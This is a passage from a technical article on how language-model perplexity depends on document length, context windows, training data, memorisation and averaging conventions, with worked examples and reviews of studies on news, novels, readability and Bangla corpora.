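No model of the time could make good use of a whole article, so the researchers tested indirectly whether surprisal with context stays constant. Context helps more as an article goes on, so if surprisal with context is constant, sentences scored without their context must become harder to predict. The researchers scored each sentence of a set of newspaper articles separately, using one model that saw only the three preceding words and another that also used grammatical structure. With both models, later sentences had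 higher surprisal. Even prepositions and words like "the" became harder to predict, which suggests that later in an article writers use common words in less predictable ways, as well as using rarer words.

In a further test, on a larger set of Wall Street Journal articles, the second sentence was an exception. It was unusually easy to predict, partly because 1.5% of second sentences began with "the terms were not disclosed".

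Verma and colleagues pointed out a gap in the argument. Sentences without context must get harder to predict if the rate is constant, but they could also get harder if the rate is rising or falling. By 2023 researchers could measure the rate directly, because GPT-2 could take a whole news article into account. The team looked at roughly the first 500 words or tokens of 10,000 test articles from the New York Times, 10,000 from news websites and 2,000 from an Arabic newspaper.

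A model that predicted each word from only the two before it reproduced the earlier finding that surprisal rises through an article. With GPT-2, surprisal instead dropped sharply at the start of articles in all three collections. It then kept falling slowly in the New York Times, rose and levelled off in the web news, and rose slowly before falling again in the Arabic newspaper. The rise in the web news happened because the model was given the title first, which made the opening words unusually easy to predict.

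The rate is clearly not constant at the start of an article, but the results are less decisive about the rest. Verma and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Giulianelli and Fernández that also used GPT-2 and reported support for constancy in newspaper articles, though not in dialogue. Part of the disagreement may be statistical, since a trend fitted to short articles mostly reflects the steep opening, while one fitted to long articles mostly reflects the flatter part.

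To separate the two effects, researchers can vary the amount of context while scoring the same part of the document. *Self-similar Organization of Information in Language* does this at points a quarter, a half and three quarters of the way through each document. For any given amount of context, the scores were nearly identical at all three points. In these books and papers, the amount of context mattered far more than position, at least after the opening. *Forgetting Transformer* (2025) describes another method, which starts the test data at a random point in each text. Any difference between the 90th and the 100th token must then come from the ten extra tokens of context, because a token's position is no longer related to the kind of sentence it appears in.

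### Length, repetition and punctuation in short passages

Adding a token to a text lowers its perplexity if the token's surprisal is below the text's mean, and raises it if the surprisal is above the mean. Later tokens usually fall below the mean because the model has more context to predict them from. Repeated words and final full stops also usually fall below it, but for other reasons.

Wang, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Perplexity by PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality*, scored 2,786 passages from Wikipedia articles with GPT-2 large. The passages ranged from 3 to 481 tokens and averaged about 87. All came from articles that Wikipedia's editors had rated highly, so the researchers expected similar perplexities if the measure reflected quality. Instead, the perplexities of passages shorter than 25 tokens varied widely, mostly between 100 and 1,000, and longer passages had lower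 values. Perplexity became relatively stable above 100 tokens.

These passages differ in content as well as length, but the paper also has examples in which the same sentences are scored separately and then joined. A 17-token sentence about rulings by the Roman emperor Nero that pleased the lower class had a perplexity of 77.3. The next sentence, "Nero was criticized as being obsessed with personal popularity", was 10 tokens long and had a perplexity of 187.9. Joined, the two had a perplexity of 60.6, lower than either alone.

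If joining the sentences had not changed any probabilities, averaging the surprisals of all 27 tokens would have given a perplexity of about 107. The difference must come from the second sentence, because the first has the same context as before. The second sentence's total surprisal fell by about 15 nats, which lowered its perplexity from 187.9 to about 40. The first sentence is about Nero's popularity with the lower class, so "Nero" and "popularity" are easier to predict in the second.

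The researchers then made the passages worse by repeating their last few tokens.

| Change to each passage | Average perplexity | Passages whose perplexity rose |
|---|---|---|
| None | 412.0 | |
| Last token repeated once | 235.4 | 70% |
| Last token repeated 9 times | 36.5 | 0.5% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated once | 35.7 | 2.4% |
| Last 10 tokens repeated 12 times | 4.8 | 0% |

A single repeated token usually raised the perplexity, but the average fell because a few very short passages with enormous perplexities dominated it. Once a pattern had repeated, the model assigned a high probability to its continuation, so further repeats had almost no surprisal. If a model could predict the second copy of a text perfectly, repeating the whole text would halve the mean surprisal and reduce a perplexity of 100 to 10.

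Removing punctuation had the opposite effect in a separate test, where average perplexity rose from 169.3 for the original passages to 279.5 without the last punctuation mark and 690.2 without any punctuation. Removing just a final full stop can raise perplexity because the full stop is often easy to predict, so the average loses a low value. Suppose a sentence has nine words with a surprisal of 5 nats each and a full stop with 0.5. Its perplexity is about 95 with the full stop and 148 without it, although the total surprisal is lower without it. In a text of 500 tokens, the same change would be barely noticeable. If two corpora consist of short messages and only one uses final full stops, this alone could produce a large difference in perplexity.

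In *What Makes Pre-trained Language Models Better Zero-shot Learners?*, Lu, Zhu and colleagues (2022) report that a short Chinese message telling someone not to get too tired had a perplexity of 17.21. When they put a string of nonsense in front of it, the perplexity fell to 5.85. They concluded that perplexity favours longer text, and suspected that dividing by the length was responsible.

Dividing by the number of tokens can't by itself explain the nonsense text's low perplexity, because each added token also adds to the total surprisal. The score is probably low because the text contains nearly the same phrase twice and the scoring model, a Chinese version of RoBERTa, uses the words on both sides, as BERT does. It could therefore use each copy to predict the other. A model that reads from left to right would have to predict the first copy without seeing the second. The example illustrates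 how repetition can lower perplexity, but it is little evidence of how length affects ordinary text.

### Feeding a long text to the model

A model's context window is the number of tokens it can take at once. The maximum is 1,024 for GPT-2, 4,096 for OLMo 2 1B and 128,000 for Llama 3.2 1B. Users often choose a smaller window to save memory and time. If a document is longer than the window, the software has to divide it, and each way of dividing it gives a different perplexity.

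The simplest way to handle a document longer than the model's context window is truncation, which scores only the beginning. Another is to split the document into chunks and score each one independently. This covers the whole text, but the model has no earlier context at the start of each chunk, so surprisal jumps back up there.

Overlapping windows reduce this problem. The software scores the first window in full, then moves the window forward by a fixed number of tokens, called the stride. In each later window, it scores only the new tokens and uses the others as context. With a window of 400 and a stride of 200, every token after the first window has at least 200 tokens of context. A stride of 1 gives every token the most context possible but requires running the model separately for each token.

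The table below shows these methods applied to the 4,000-token document from the invented example, on the assumption that surprisal depends only on how much context the model can see.

| Method | Runs of the model | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Whole document in one window | 1 | 13.4 |
| Truncation to the first 400 tokens | 1 | 16.3 |
| Ten separate chunks of 400 | 10 | 16.3 |
| Windows of 400, stride 200 | 19 | 14.7 |
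| Windows of 400, stride 1 | 3,601 | 14.4 |

Splitting the long document into separate chunks of 400 tokens gives it the same perplexity as a 400-token document. A stride of 200 tokens removes more than half of the excess over 13.4 for about twice the computation, and shorter strides reduce it very little further. No stride removes all of it, because no token ever has more than 399 others in its context.

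Hugging Face demonstrates the effect with GPT-2 large and a collection of Wikipedia articles. The perplexity was 19.44 when the text was split into separate chunks of 1,024 tokens, and 16.44 when the chunks overlapped, with a stride of 512 tokens. Since the model and the text were the same, the 15% reduction came entirely from the extra context. The demonstration joins all the articles into one long sequence before scoring, so the model reads the start of each article with the end of the previous one as context. Joining the articles saves time, but it can make a collection of short documents look more like one long document. If neighbouring documents are related, the end of one will also help the model predict the start of the next.

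A program can also either leave out the first token or put a special start token before the text, so that the model can predict the first real token from it. In the invented example, leaving out the first token lowers the perplexity of the 25-token document from 34.4 to 31.7, but changes that of the 4,000-token document by only 0.01. A comparison that includes short texts should therefore use the same setting throughout and report it.

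### Perplexity from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens

Cheng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Perplexity*, measured the effect of input length on more recent models. Their test, LengthBenchmark, uses text from C4 in inputs of 1,024 to 8,192 tokens. They scored each input in two ways. The direct method gives the model the whole input at once, while the other limits it to a fixed window of 1,024 tokens at a time.

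| Model | Direct, 1,024 tokens | Direct, 2,048 | Direct, 4,096 | Direct, 8,192 | Fixed window, every length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.81 | 12.94 | 12.08 | 11.24 | 13.97 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 15.73 | 14.65 | 13.89 | 12.93 | 15.71 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 13.07 | 12.23 | 11.22 | 10.31 | 13.05 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.17 | 9.55 | 8.83 | 8.16 | 10.12 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 10.06 | 9.44 | 8.71 | 8.05 | 10.09 |

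With the direct method, every model's perplexity was 18 to 21% lower on the longest inputs than on the shortest. This drop, equivalent to about 0.3 bits per token, occurred at lengths where one might have expected length to stop mattering.

The fixed-window scores do not change with length because the context is capped. An input of 8,192 tokens gives the model no more context than one of 1,024. These scores are almost the same as the direct scores at 1,024 tokens because the researchers' formula averages over all the tokens in each window, including those near its start. Hugging Face's recommended procedure counts only the new tokens in each window, so it would have produced somewhat lower scores.

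Cheng and colleagues describe the gap between the two methods as a bias that underestimates models on long inputs. It is perhaps better to say that the methods measure different things, since one measures prediction with up to 1,024 tokens of context and the other with as much as the input provides. When comparing corpora, a cap usefully limits how much long documents gain from their length. However, it doesn't help documents shorter than the window, which still have less context than the long ones. The size of the window also has a large effect, as increasing it from 16 to 1,024 tokens lowered perplexity by 57 to 62%.

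In the table, Llama 3.2 3B has a higher perplexity than the smaller Llama 3.2 1B at every length. This is suspicious because a larger model from the same family normally predicts the same text better. The paper doesn't explain the result, but the two models may not have been equivalent versions. For example, one may have received extra training as a chatbot. The comparison between these two models is therefore doubtful, but the effect of length still holds because it appears within each of the five models.

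The researchers also tested compressed versions of Llama 3.2 1B, which store the model's parameters with less precision to save memory. One version, compressed with a method called HQQ, had a perplexity of 16.4 at 1,024 tokens, worse than the original's 13.8. At 8,192 tokens, its perplexity was 13.8, the same as the original's at 1,024. Comparing the two models at these different lengths would make compression seem harmless.

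### Scoring only the tokens that need distant context

Ordinary perplexity is also an insensitive test of how well a model uses a long context. Most tokens in a long document are either predictable from the nearby words or not predictable at all, so the distant context makes no difference to them. A model that uses only the last 1,000 tokens may therefore have only a slightly higher perplexity than one that uses the whole document.

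In *What is wrong with perplexity for long-context language modeling?* (2025), Fang and colleagues proposed an alternative, LongPPL, which scores only the tokens that depend on distant context. In a novel, such a token might be the surname of a character who last appeared fifty pages earlier. Scoring the text twice, once with the full context and once with only the last part of it, identifies these tokens as the ones whose surprisal is much lower with the full context. LongPPL makes sense for testing how well a model uses long documents. It is less suitable for comparing corpora, because it ignores most of the text, and a corpus of short documents may contain no such tokens.

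## Subject, style and the scoring model's training data

Two corpora matched for document length can still differ in perplexity per byte. The corpus with the higher perplexity may be inherently less predictable, or the scoring model may have learned less about that kind of text. One model's score can't separate these explanations, because mean surprisal is the sum of both effects.

### Entropy and divergence

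At one position in a text, let $p(x)$ be the true probability that token $x$ comes next and $q(x)$ the probability the scoring model gives it. Since $-\log q = -\log p + \log(p/q)$, the expected surprisal splits into two terms:

$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x)=\underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log p(x)}_{\text{entropy}}+\underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{\text{divergence}}$$

The first term is the entropy of the source, and the second is the extra surprisal that arises because the model's probabilities differ from the true ones. The same split applies at every position, so it also applies to the average over a text.

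Divergence is never negative. For any positive number $z$, $\ln z \le z-1$, so in nats

$$-\text{divergence}=\sum_x p(x)\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\le\sum_x p(x)\left(\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}-1\right)=\sum_x q(x)-\sum_x p(x)=0.$$

Wrong probabilities can therefore only raise the expected surprisal.

Coin tosses illustrate the split. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit per toss. A coin that lands heads 90% of the time has an entropy of only 0.47 bits, because heads is usually the right guess. A model that always assigns heads and tails a probability of one half each has a surprisal of 1 bit on every toss of either coin, so both coins have a perplexity of 2 under this model. The table also includes a model that assigns heads a probability of 90%.

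| Coin | Scoring model | Entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) | Mean surprisal (bits) | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair | Fair | 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 90/10 | Fair | 0.47 | 0.53 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| Fair | 90/10 | 1.00 | 0.74 | 1.74 | 3.33 |
| 90/10 | 90/10 | 0.47 | 0 | 0.47 | 1.38 |

The fair-coin model's scores alone don't show that one coin is easier to predict. The 90/10 model's score of 0.47 bits on the biased coin does, because that coin's entropy can't be higher than the score. *Interpreting Classical Readability Formulae as Surprisal* (2026) notes the general rule that entropy is the minimum of mean surprisal over all models.

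Researchers can only try a few models, and a better one might always lower the score. Any ordinary model, for example, would predict the binary digits of pi no better than tosses of a fair coin, but a program that calculates pi would predict every digit. Testing several models can therefore show that a corpus is more predictable than it first seemed, but not that it is truly unpredictable.

When two models score the same text, the difference between their scores is a difference in divergence, because the text's entropy is the same for both. A model trained on the text's domain is therefore a useful comparison. Suppose, with invented figures, that a general model scores 1.0 bits per byte on legal contracts and 0.8 on news. A researcher gives one copy of the model extra training on other contracts and another copy the same amount of extra training on other news. The scores on the original texts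 fall to 0.6 for contracts and 0.75 for news. At least 0.4 of the general model's 1.0 bits on contracts was therefore divergence, and contracts now score lower than news. If both scores had fallen by the same amount, the remaining gap could have been a difference in entropy or in how hard the two kinds of text are to learn.

### Six models and 546 kinds of text

In *A Benchmark for Evaluating Language Model Fit*, Magnusson, Bhagia and colleagues (2023) trained six billion-parameter models that differed only in their training corpus. Each used the same tokenizer and was trained on about 150 billion tokens. The researchers then scored the models on Paloma, a benchmark that divides text from 16 sources into 546 domains, such as a Reddit forum, an academic field or a programming language.

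Three of the training corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and mC4, came entirely from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The other three, the Pile, RedPajama and Dolma, also included curated sources such as academic papers and code. The models trained only on web pages had extremely high perplexity on a few domains. The C4 model's perplexity was 391,171 on a collection of scientific preprints. On programs in Max, a language for making music, the RefinedWeb model's was 21,652 and the mC4 model's was 1,409.

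With this tokenizer, a model that gave every token equal probability would have had a perplexity of only about 50,000 on the preprints. The C4 model's perplexity was far higher because it gave high probability to the wrong tokens. The preprints contained a lot of LaTeX, the markup language in which scientists typeset formulas. LaTeX is full of curly brackets, and C4's creators had discarded every web page with a curly bracket in order to remove computer code. The scientific content doesn't explain the result, since the same model had a perplexity of 14 on a second collection of academic papers that overlaps with the first. A researcher who used this model to compare the preprints with news might conclude that physics writing is unpredictable, when the high perplexity comes from the file format.

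The models trained on mixed corpora had much steadier scores. Even so, the Pile model did unusually well on some scientific fields and programming languages, probably because its training data included similar text.

Magnusson and colleagues also ranked the domains by median perplexity across the six models, as a rough guide to each domain's inherent difficulty. The median is a sensible choice because a gap in one model's training data hardly affects it. But if the same kind of text is missing from most of the models' training data, the median will make that mismatch look like difficulty.

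Document length also affected some comparisons. Short posts from the social network Gab had high perplexities, while long threads from the message board 4chan had lower ones. The researchers had included both sites to study toxic language but concluded that the difference probably had little to do with toxicity and more to do with the amount of context.

About half of Pythia 7B's total surprisal on pages from 100 websites came from 5% of the vocabulary entries. Common tokens are easier to predict on average than rare ones, but they occur so often that their surprisal adds up. Suppose commas make up 5% of the tokens in a medical corpus, with a mean surprisal of 2.5 bits, while drug names make up 0.5%, with 10 bits each. Commas then contribute 0.125 bits to the mean surprisal per token and drug names only 0.05. A difference in perplexity between medical and sports articles could therefore come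 more from punctuation and sentence structure than from medical terms. Adding up the surprisal separately for each vocabulary entry would show where the difference comes from.

### Gaps that close as models grow

A larger or better-trained model changes the divergence but not the entropy of the text. If the gap between two corpora changes as models grow, the change must come from divergence.

Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, measured such gaps with 255 small models, 85 trained on each of three corpora. The largest training runs used 100 times as much computation as the smallest. One test used MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects. For models trained on the Nemotron-CC corpus, the loss at the smallest scale was 3.16 on humanities questions and 2.45 on science and technology questions. At the largest scale, the losses were about 1.61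 and 1.56. The gap shrank from 0.71 to 0.05, so over 90% of it had come from divergence. The result depended on the training data. For models trained on DCLM, a corpus of filtered web pages, the humanities started 21% behind and were still 12% behind at the largest scale.

Another test compared regional varieties of English using the International Corpus of English. This collection has about a million words per variety, in texts of about 2,000 words, gathered in the same way in each country. Matching the texts in this way removes most of the effect of length and some of the effect of subject. The researchers used only the written texts and measured bits per byte. Every variety became easier to predict as the models grew, but the gaps to US English developed differently:

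| Variety | Change in the gap to US English for each tenfold increase in computation |
|---|---|
| Canada | narrows by 0.3 to 0.5 percentage points |
| Singapore | roughly constant |
| Nigeria | widens by 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | widens by 0.5 to 0.9 points |

The ranking of English varieties by predictability depends on the size of the scoring model. With one training corpus, Singaporean English was harder to predict than Nigerian English for the smaller models and easier for the larger ones.

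Across ten varieties, the gap tended to narrow more, or widen less, for countries that had more English speakers online when the texts were collected. The correlation was at least 0.82 for each training corpus. The gap at the smallest scale was not clearly related to the number of speakers. Held and colleagues take this as evidence that the amount of training text from a region affects how quickly models improve on it. Model size affected the gap more than the amount of training did. Larger models trained on the same amount of text had different gaps, while training a small model on more text lowered the scores for all regions almost in parallel.

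The widening gaps are harder to interpret than the narrowing ones, because they are percentages. The researchers assume that the bits per byte of each variety follow a power law in the amount of computation $F$, which makes the ratio between a variety and US English

$$G(F)=\gamma F^{\Delta\beta}.$$

Here $\gamma$ reflects the initial gap, and $\Delta\beta$ is positive if the gap widens and negative if it narrows. The formula has no constant term for entropy, so a fixed difference in entropy would look like a slowly widening gap. Suppose US English falls from 1.20 to 0.90 bits per byte over two tenfold increases in computation, and another variety stays 0.05 bits higher. The relative gap grows from 4.2% to 5.6%, or 0.7 points per tenfold increase, which is within the range measured for Nigeria and Sri Lanka. A fixed difference in entropy could therefore account for part or all of the widening.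 It can't account for the result for Canada, where the gap narrowed even as a percentage, so the models must have been catching up on Canadian English.

### Memorised texts and texts newer than the model

The split into entropy and divergence holds on average for new text from a source, but not for a particular text the model has already seen. A model that has memorised a document can assign it a surprisal far below the entropy of the source, so a low score from that model is not evidence that the writing is predictable. This is most likely to happen with famous texts, because so many copies of them are online.

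Magnusson and colleagues tried to keep Paloma's test documents out of the training data by removing any document that shared a paragraph with Paloma. They ignored paragraphs of fewer than 13 words, which can match by coincidence, and did not filter code, where short lines recur constantly. They also searched only for exact copies, so a lightly edited version of a test document could have stayed in the training data.

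People who use a ready-made model can't clean its training data, but they can choose texts written after the data ends. *Language Model Perplexity Predicts Scientific Surprise and Transformative Impact* (2025) does this with scientific abstracts, using only papers published after each model's cutoff date. One dataset contained only papers from before 2020, so the researchers could use only GPT-2, their oldest model, for it.

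Scoring only texts written after the model's training cutoff avoids memorisation, but these texts contain names, events and terms that were not in the training data. GPT-2 dates from 2019, so it assigns a low probability to the first mention of "COVID-19" in a medical abstract, although it can predict later mentions from context. If a corpus spans the cutoff, older documents may have lower perplexity because the model has memorised them, and newer ones may have higher perplexity because their subjects are unfamiliar. Together, these effects could make writing appear to become suddenly less predictable. Scoring the corpus with a second model that has a later cutoff can help check for this. If the jump in perplexity moves to the later date, it comes from the models rather than from a change in the writing.

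The study of abstracts also found that replacing words with synonyms usually changed an abstract's perplexity by less than half a standard deviation, so the differences between papers were not mainly due to the choice between synonyms. This doesn't establish that a high perplexity reflects original ideas, because an abstract from a small field could score just as high if the model's training data contained few papers like it.

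### Canonical novels and bestsellers

Style raises the same problem as subject, because what counts as unusual depends on the kind of writing. *Surprisal and Metaphor Novelty Judgments* (2026) notes that a metaphor may seem new in an academic text and conventional in fiction, so it reports perplexity separately for each genre and model.

*Perplexing Canon* (Wu, Feldkamp Moreira and colleagues, 2024) tested whether novels with a high literary reputation are less predictable than others. The researchers scored 9,089 novels published in the United States between 1880 and 2000. They counted 745 as canonical because the books had been finalists for major prizes, belonged to the Penguin Classics series, or were by authors who appear in the Norton anthologies or often on university reading lists. The canonical novels' average perplexity was 22% higher than that of the others under GPT-2, 23% higher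 under the larger GPT-2 XL, and 25% higher under a small model that the researchers had trained only on news articles. These differences are roughly 0.3 bits per token. The two groups overlapped considerably, so perplexity would be a poor guide to the reputation of any single book.

The news model gave these averages for different groups of books:

| Group | Average perplexity |
|---|---|
| Bestsellers | 64.1 |
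| Not canonical | 67.9 |
| Prize finalists and winners | 73.1 |
| Classics and teaching lists | 85.2 |

Wu and colleagues trained the news model because GPT-2 might have memorised some of the novels. The three models ranked the books similarly, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.93, and the researchers concluded that they could rule out this bias. The high correlation doesn't quite rule it out, because GPT-2 could have memorised a few hundred famous books without much effect on the ranking of 9,000. But memorisation would have lowered the perplexity of the classics, so it can't explain why they scored higher.

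Book length is also unlikely to explain the gap. Only 2.9% of the books had fewer than 35,000 words, and the researchers used overlapping windows of 1,024 tokens, which gave nearly every token at least 512 tokens of context. Prolific authors could have distorted the averages, so the researchers repeated the analysis with one randomly chosen book per author. The gap remained, at 34.3 against 28.4 under GPT-2.

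Publication date is a more serious concern. Wu and colleagues deliberately ignored it and treated the models as an abstract "contemporary reader". A novel from 1890 may have a higher perplexity than one from 1990 simply because English has changed. If the canonical books are older on average, this would account for part of the gap. Bizzoni, Feldkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Good Books are Complex Matters*, used the same novels and report that the number of books in their prestigious and bestselling categories is fairly steady across the decades. But if the collection contains more novels from later decades, the classics would still be older on average than the rest. Comparing books from the same decade would show whether publication date explains part of the gap.

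Differences in vocabulary and grammar clearly contribute to the difference in perplexity. The canonical novels used a slightly wider range of words and more nouns and adjectives for each verb, 1.62 against 1.50. That ratio was one of the features most strongly correlated with perplexity. These differences are part of the answer if the question is whether classics have a denser style, but a competing explanation if it is whether their stories are more original.

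Perplexity varies between books for different reasons. Charles Webb's *The Graduate*, written in short, plain sentences, had the lowest perplexity of all, 8.9 under GPT-2. James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake*, which is full of invented words, had the highest, 306. Joel Chandler Harris's *Nights with Uncle Remus* also scored very high, but mainly because Harris spells the dialogue to imitate a dialect. An edition with the same story and sentences in modern spelling would presumably score much lower.

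Bizzoni and colleagues found the highest perplexities among canonical books and those by Nobel laureates. Bestsellers and books with high reader ratings on Goodreads had below-average perplexity. They also trained a program to recognise each group from features such as vocabulary, sentence structure and perplexity. Removing perplexity lowered its score for award-listed books from 0.70 to 0.63 and for Nobel laureates from 0.76 to 0.68, but barely changed its score for bestsellers. Perplexity evidently contains some information that simpler measures of style lack. The Nobel result is especially uncertain because only 18 authors wrote the 85 books. If the program was trained on some books by an author and tested on others, it may have learned to recognise the author.

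These results do not independently confirm those of Wu and colleagues, because the two papers share a collection, a method and several authors. In a follow-up, Bizzoni, Nielbo and Feldkamp (2025) report that novels rated more complex by measures that include perplexity divide opinion more on Goodreads, so a high perplexity does not mean that readers like a book more.

### The uneven link with readability

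In the same collection of novels, harder texts tended to have higher perplexity. The Automated Readability Index, a formula based on the length of words and sentences, correlated with perplexity at between 0.51 and 0.64, depending on the model. But Wu and colleagues mention a 2020 study by Miaschi and colleagues in which perplexity was unrelated to a measure of readability, as well as evidence that models may give lower perplexity to texts for adults than to texts for younger readers.

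That evidence comes from *Supervised and unsupervised neural approaches to text readability* (Martinc, Pollak and Robnik-Šikonja, 2021), which describes a text with low perplexity as predictable and "aligned with the training set". A children's story may be easy to read and still have high perplexity under a model trained mostly on adult prose. Length could also raise the perplexity of the simple texts, because they are often shorter. In one of the paper's collections, news articles rewritten for schools averaged 332 tokens for the second grade and 990 for the twelfth.

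Martinc and colleagues also describe an older method that handles familiarity better. In 2009, Petersen and Ostendorf trained language models on ordinary encyclopedia and news articles and others on simplified versions, then scored each document with both kinds. A document that had low perplexity under the models trained on ordinary articles and high perplexity under those trained on simplified ones probably had a high reading level. The document's entropy is the same for both kinds of model, so comparing their surprisals shows which kind of writing the document resembles more.

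*Eye Tracking Based Cognitive Evaluation of Automatic Readability Assessment Methods* (Gruteke Klein, Frenkel and colleagues, 2025) holds content constant by comparing 30 Guardian articles with versions simplified by language teachers. The study recorded the eye movements of 638 adults, each of whom read some paragraphs in the original and others in the simplified form. Native speakers spent 12 milliseconds less per word on the simplified text, and other participants spent 32 milliseconds less.

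Mean surprisal under Pythia 70M, a small language model, fell from 5.01 bits per word in the originals to 4.77 in the simplified versions. The simplified paragraphs provided less context, at 97 words instead of 120, so the amount of context can't explain the drop. Shorter and more common words can explain much of it. Average word length fell from 4.91 letters to 4.72. Dividing surprisal by word length gives 1.02 and 1.01 bits per letter, so the 5% difference per word shrinks to about 1% per letter.

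The researchers then tested which measures could predict how much easier a passage became. Surprisal was generally the best predictor. Traditional readability formulas, two commercial systems and ratings by large language models such as GPT-5 all predicted poorly. Predictability is therefore connected to ease of reading, at least across versions of the same English news article. The connection is weaker when texts differ in subject or audience, because their familiarity to the model then varies too.

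Gruteke Klein and colleagues compared 32 models and found that the models with lower perplexity, which predict text better, were generally worse at predicting reading times. The effect was much smaller when they compared two versions of the same passage. A powerful model may easily predict rare names and technical facts that most people would find hard to predict.

Ease of reading also differs from understanding. Earlier studies found that native speakers understood the original and simplified versions almost equally well, even though they read them at different speeds. Černý, Kvapilíková and Cinková (2026) point out in *Glitter*, which deals with administrative documents, that some texts are highly predictable to language models but incomprehensible to people.

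### Newspapers and literature in Bangla

The studies of novels used one model to score every book. Bhattacharyya and Bhattacharya (2026), in *Lexical and Statistical Analysis of Bangla Newspaper and Literature*, trained separate models for each kind of text. They compared a corpus of Bangla literature with a much larger one of newspaper articles. They took five samples of about four million sentences from each corpus, trained simple models on nine tenths of each sample and scored the remaining tenth. They repeated this for English with news from 2007 to 2024 and books from Project Gutenberg, an online library.

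| Context used by the model | Bangla literature | Bangla newspapers | English literature | English newspapers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8,423 | 5,230 | 2,614 | 1,896 |
| Preceding word | 2,004 | 881 | 960 | 391 |
| Two preceding words | 13,430 | 6,348 | 8,363 | 1,654 |

Literature had the higher perplexity in every comparison, which the researchers attribute to its richer vocabulary and more varied sentences. Training on each corpus separately avoids using a model whose training data favours newspapers over novels. This doesn't remove the divergence between model and corpus, because a model can still learn one corpus less well than the other.

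The table contains evidence of this. Extra context can't hurt an ideal predictor on average, but adding a second word of context raises the perplexity for Bangla literature from 2,004 to 13,430, an increase of about 2.7 bits per word. At least that much of the two-word model's surprisal must be divergence, probably because most three-word sequences were too rare for the model to learn. The scores with two words of context therefore reflect the shortage of training data more than the predictability of Bangla literature.

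The newspaper models were also trained on more words. The researchers matched the samples by number of sentences, but sentences average 13.2 words in the newspapers and only 8.6 in the literature, so four million sentences contain about 53 million words of news and 34 million of literature. The paper also describes the five samples as non-overlapping, but five samples of four million sentences would require 20 million, and the literary corpus has only 12 million. The literary samples must have overlapped or been smaller than stated, so the close agreement between them is weaker evidence than it looks.

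Training data is a less convincing explanation for the gap when the models use no context. These models use only the frequency of each word, which they can estimate well from 34 million words, yet literature was still 0.69 bits per word harder to predict. Vocabulary size is also evidence against this explanation. Ten million words of literature contained about 803,000 different words, while the same amount of news contained 395,000.

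In samples of 1,000 words, however, the newspapers had the more varied vocabulary. Literature overtook them only at around a million words. This suggests that much of the variety in the literary corpus is between authors and works, and that each work is fairly consistent. Unlike a model that uses only two words of context, a modern language model can adapt to an author's vocabulary, so the gap might be smaller if a modern model scored whole books.

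The period a corpus covers could also add to its variety. Project Gutenberg consists mostly of out-of-copyright books written over several centuries, while the English news covers less than two decades. Spelling and vocabulary changed greatly over those centuries, so each book would be harder to predict for a model trained on all of them together, whether or not literary writing is more varied than journalism.

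## Combining documents into one figure for a corpus

Each document in a corpus has its own perplexity. Researchers combine these values into "the perplexity of the corpus" in at least three ways, and the results can differ more than twentyfold for the same documents.

### Three averages of the same five documents

Suppose a small corpus consists of two long reports and three short messages.

| Document | Tokens | Mean surprisal (nats) | Total surprisal (nats) | Perplexity |
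|---|---|---|---|---|
| Report 1 | 6,000 | 2.0 | 12,000 | 7.4 |
| Report 2 | 3,800 | 2.3 | 8,740 | 10.0 |
| Message 1 | 120 | 3.0 | 360 | 20.1 |
| Message 2 | 70 | 3.4 | 238 | 30.0 |
| Message 3 | 10 | 7.0 | 70 | 1,096.6 |

Let $n_d$ be the number of tokens in document $d$, $H_d$ its mean surprisal in nats and $D$ the number of documents. The three figures are

$$\text{pooled}=\exp\!\left(\frac{\sum_d n_d H_d}{\sum_d n_d}\right)=e^{21{,}408/10{,}000}=8.5,$$

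$$\text{average surprisal per document}=\exp\!\left(\frac{1}{D}\sum_d H_d\right)=e^{3.54}=34.5,$$

$$\text{average perplexity}=\frac{1}{D}\sum_d e^{H_d}=232.8.$$

Pooled perplexity measures how hard it is to predict a token picked at random from the whole corpus. It also determines the size of the compressed corpus. The two reports contain 98% of the tokens, so the messages hardly affect pooled perplexity.

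Averaging the documents' mean surprisals and then exponentiating gives the geometric mean of their perplexities. This method gives every document the same weight, so it suits questions about documents, such as how predictable a typical message or abstract is.

The average perplexity is the expected perplexity of a document picked at random. Few research questions need that value, and here a single ten-token message contributes 94% of the sum of the perplexities.

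The two per-document figures also depend on what counts as a document. If the three messages belong to one thread and the researcher joins them into one document, the geometric mean falls from 34.5 to 12.8. The pooled figure stays at 8.5, apart from any effect of the extra context.

Real corpora can be just as lopsided. *Counting Documents Is Not Counting Text* (Foppiano, 2026) analysed 7.9 million PDF files from the web. About 3% of the files that contained text held half of all the tokens, while the 46% of files with three pages or fewer held only 6.5%. A pooled perplexity would therefore mostly describe long documents, while a per-document average would mostly describe short ones. Files made with TeX, the typesetting system behind LaTeX, were 1.7% of the documents but 4.1% of the tokens, so pooling would give them more than twice the weight they have in a per-document average.

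For the same reason, a limit on file size can greatly change the pooled figure. The crawler that collected the files truncated each one at one mebibyte, which affected 23% of the documents, and these held 63% of the text.

### The same name in different software

Evaluation programs use different definitions. The UK AI Security Institute's testing software offers both the pooled figure and the geometric mean, according to its documentation page *Perplexity*. Another common program, lm-evaluation-harness, pools documents by their number of words or bytes, according to its *Metrics* page. It also has a metric called "perplexity" for tasks in which the model scores one answer. This metric averages the answers' total surprisals without dividing by their length, so it would give extremely high values for whole documents.

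Hugging Face's *Perplexity Metric* takes the plain average of the texts' perplexities. Its example uses GPT-2 to score the strings "lorem ipsum", "Happy Birthday!" and "Bienvenue". The average is 647, but the first string's perplexity is only 32, so the other two must average about 950.

Some papers state which definition they use. *The Pile* (2021) weights its component datasets by size, and *Dual Attention Residuals* (2026) pools tokens or bytes across the 16 sources of the Paloma benchmark. The choice matters in the second paper because its baseline model's perplexity was 44 on C4 and 631 on 4chan. Figures from two papers or programs can be safely compared only if both use the same definition.

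### Why a few odd texts can dominate

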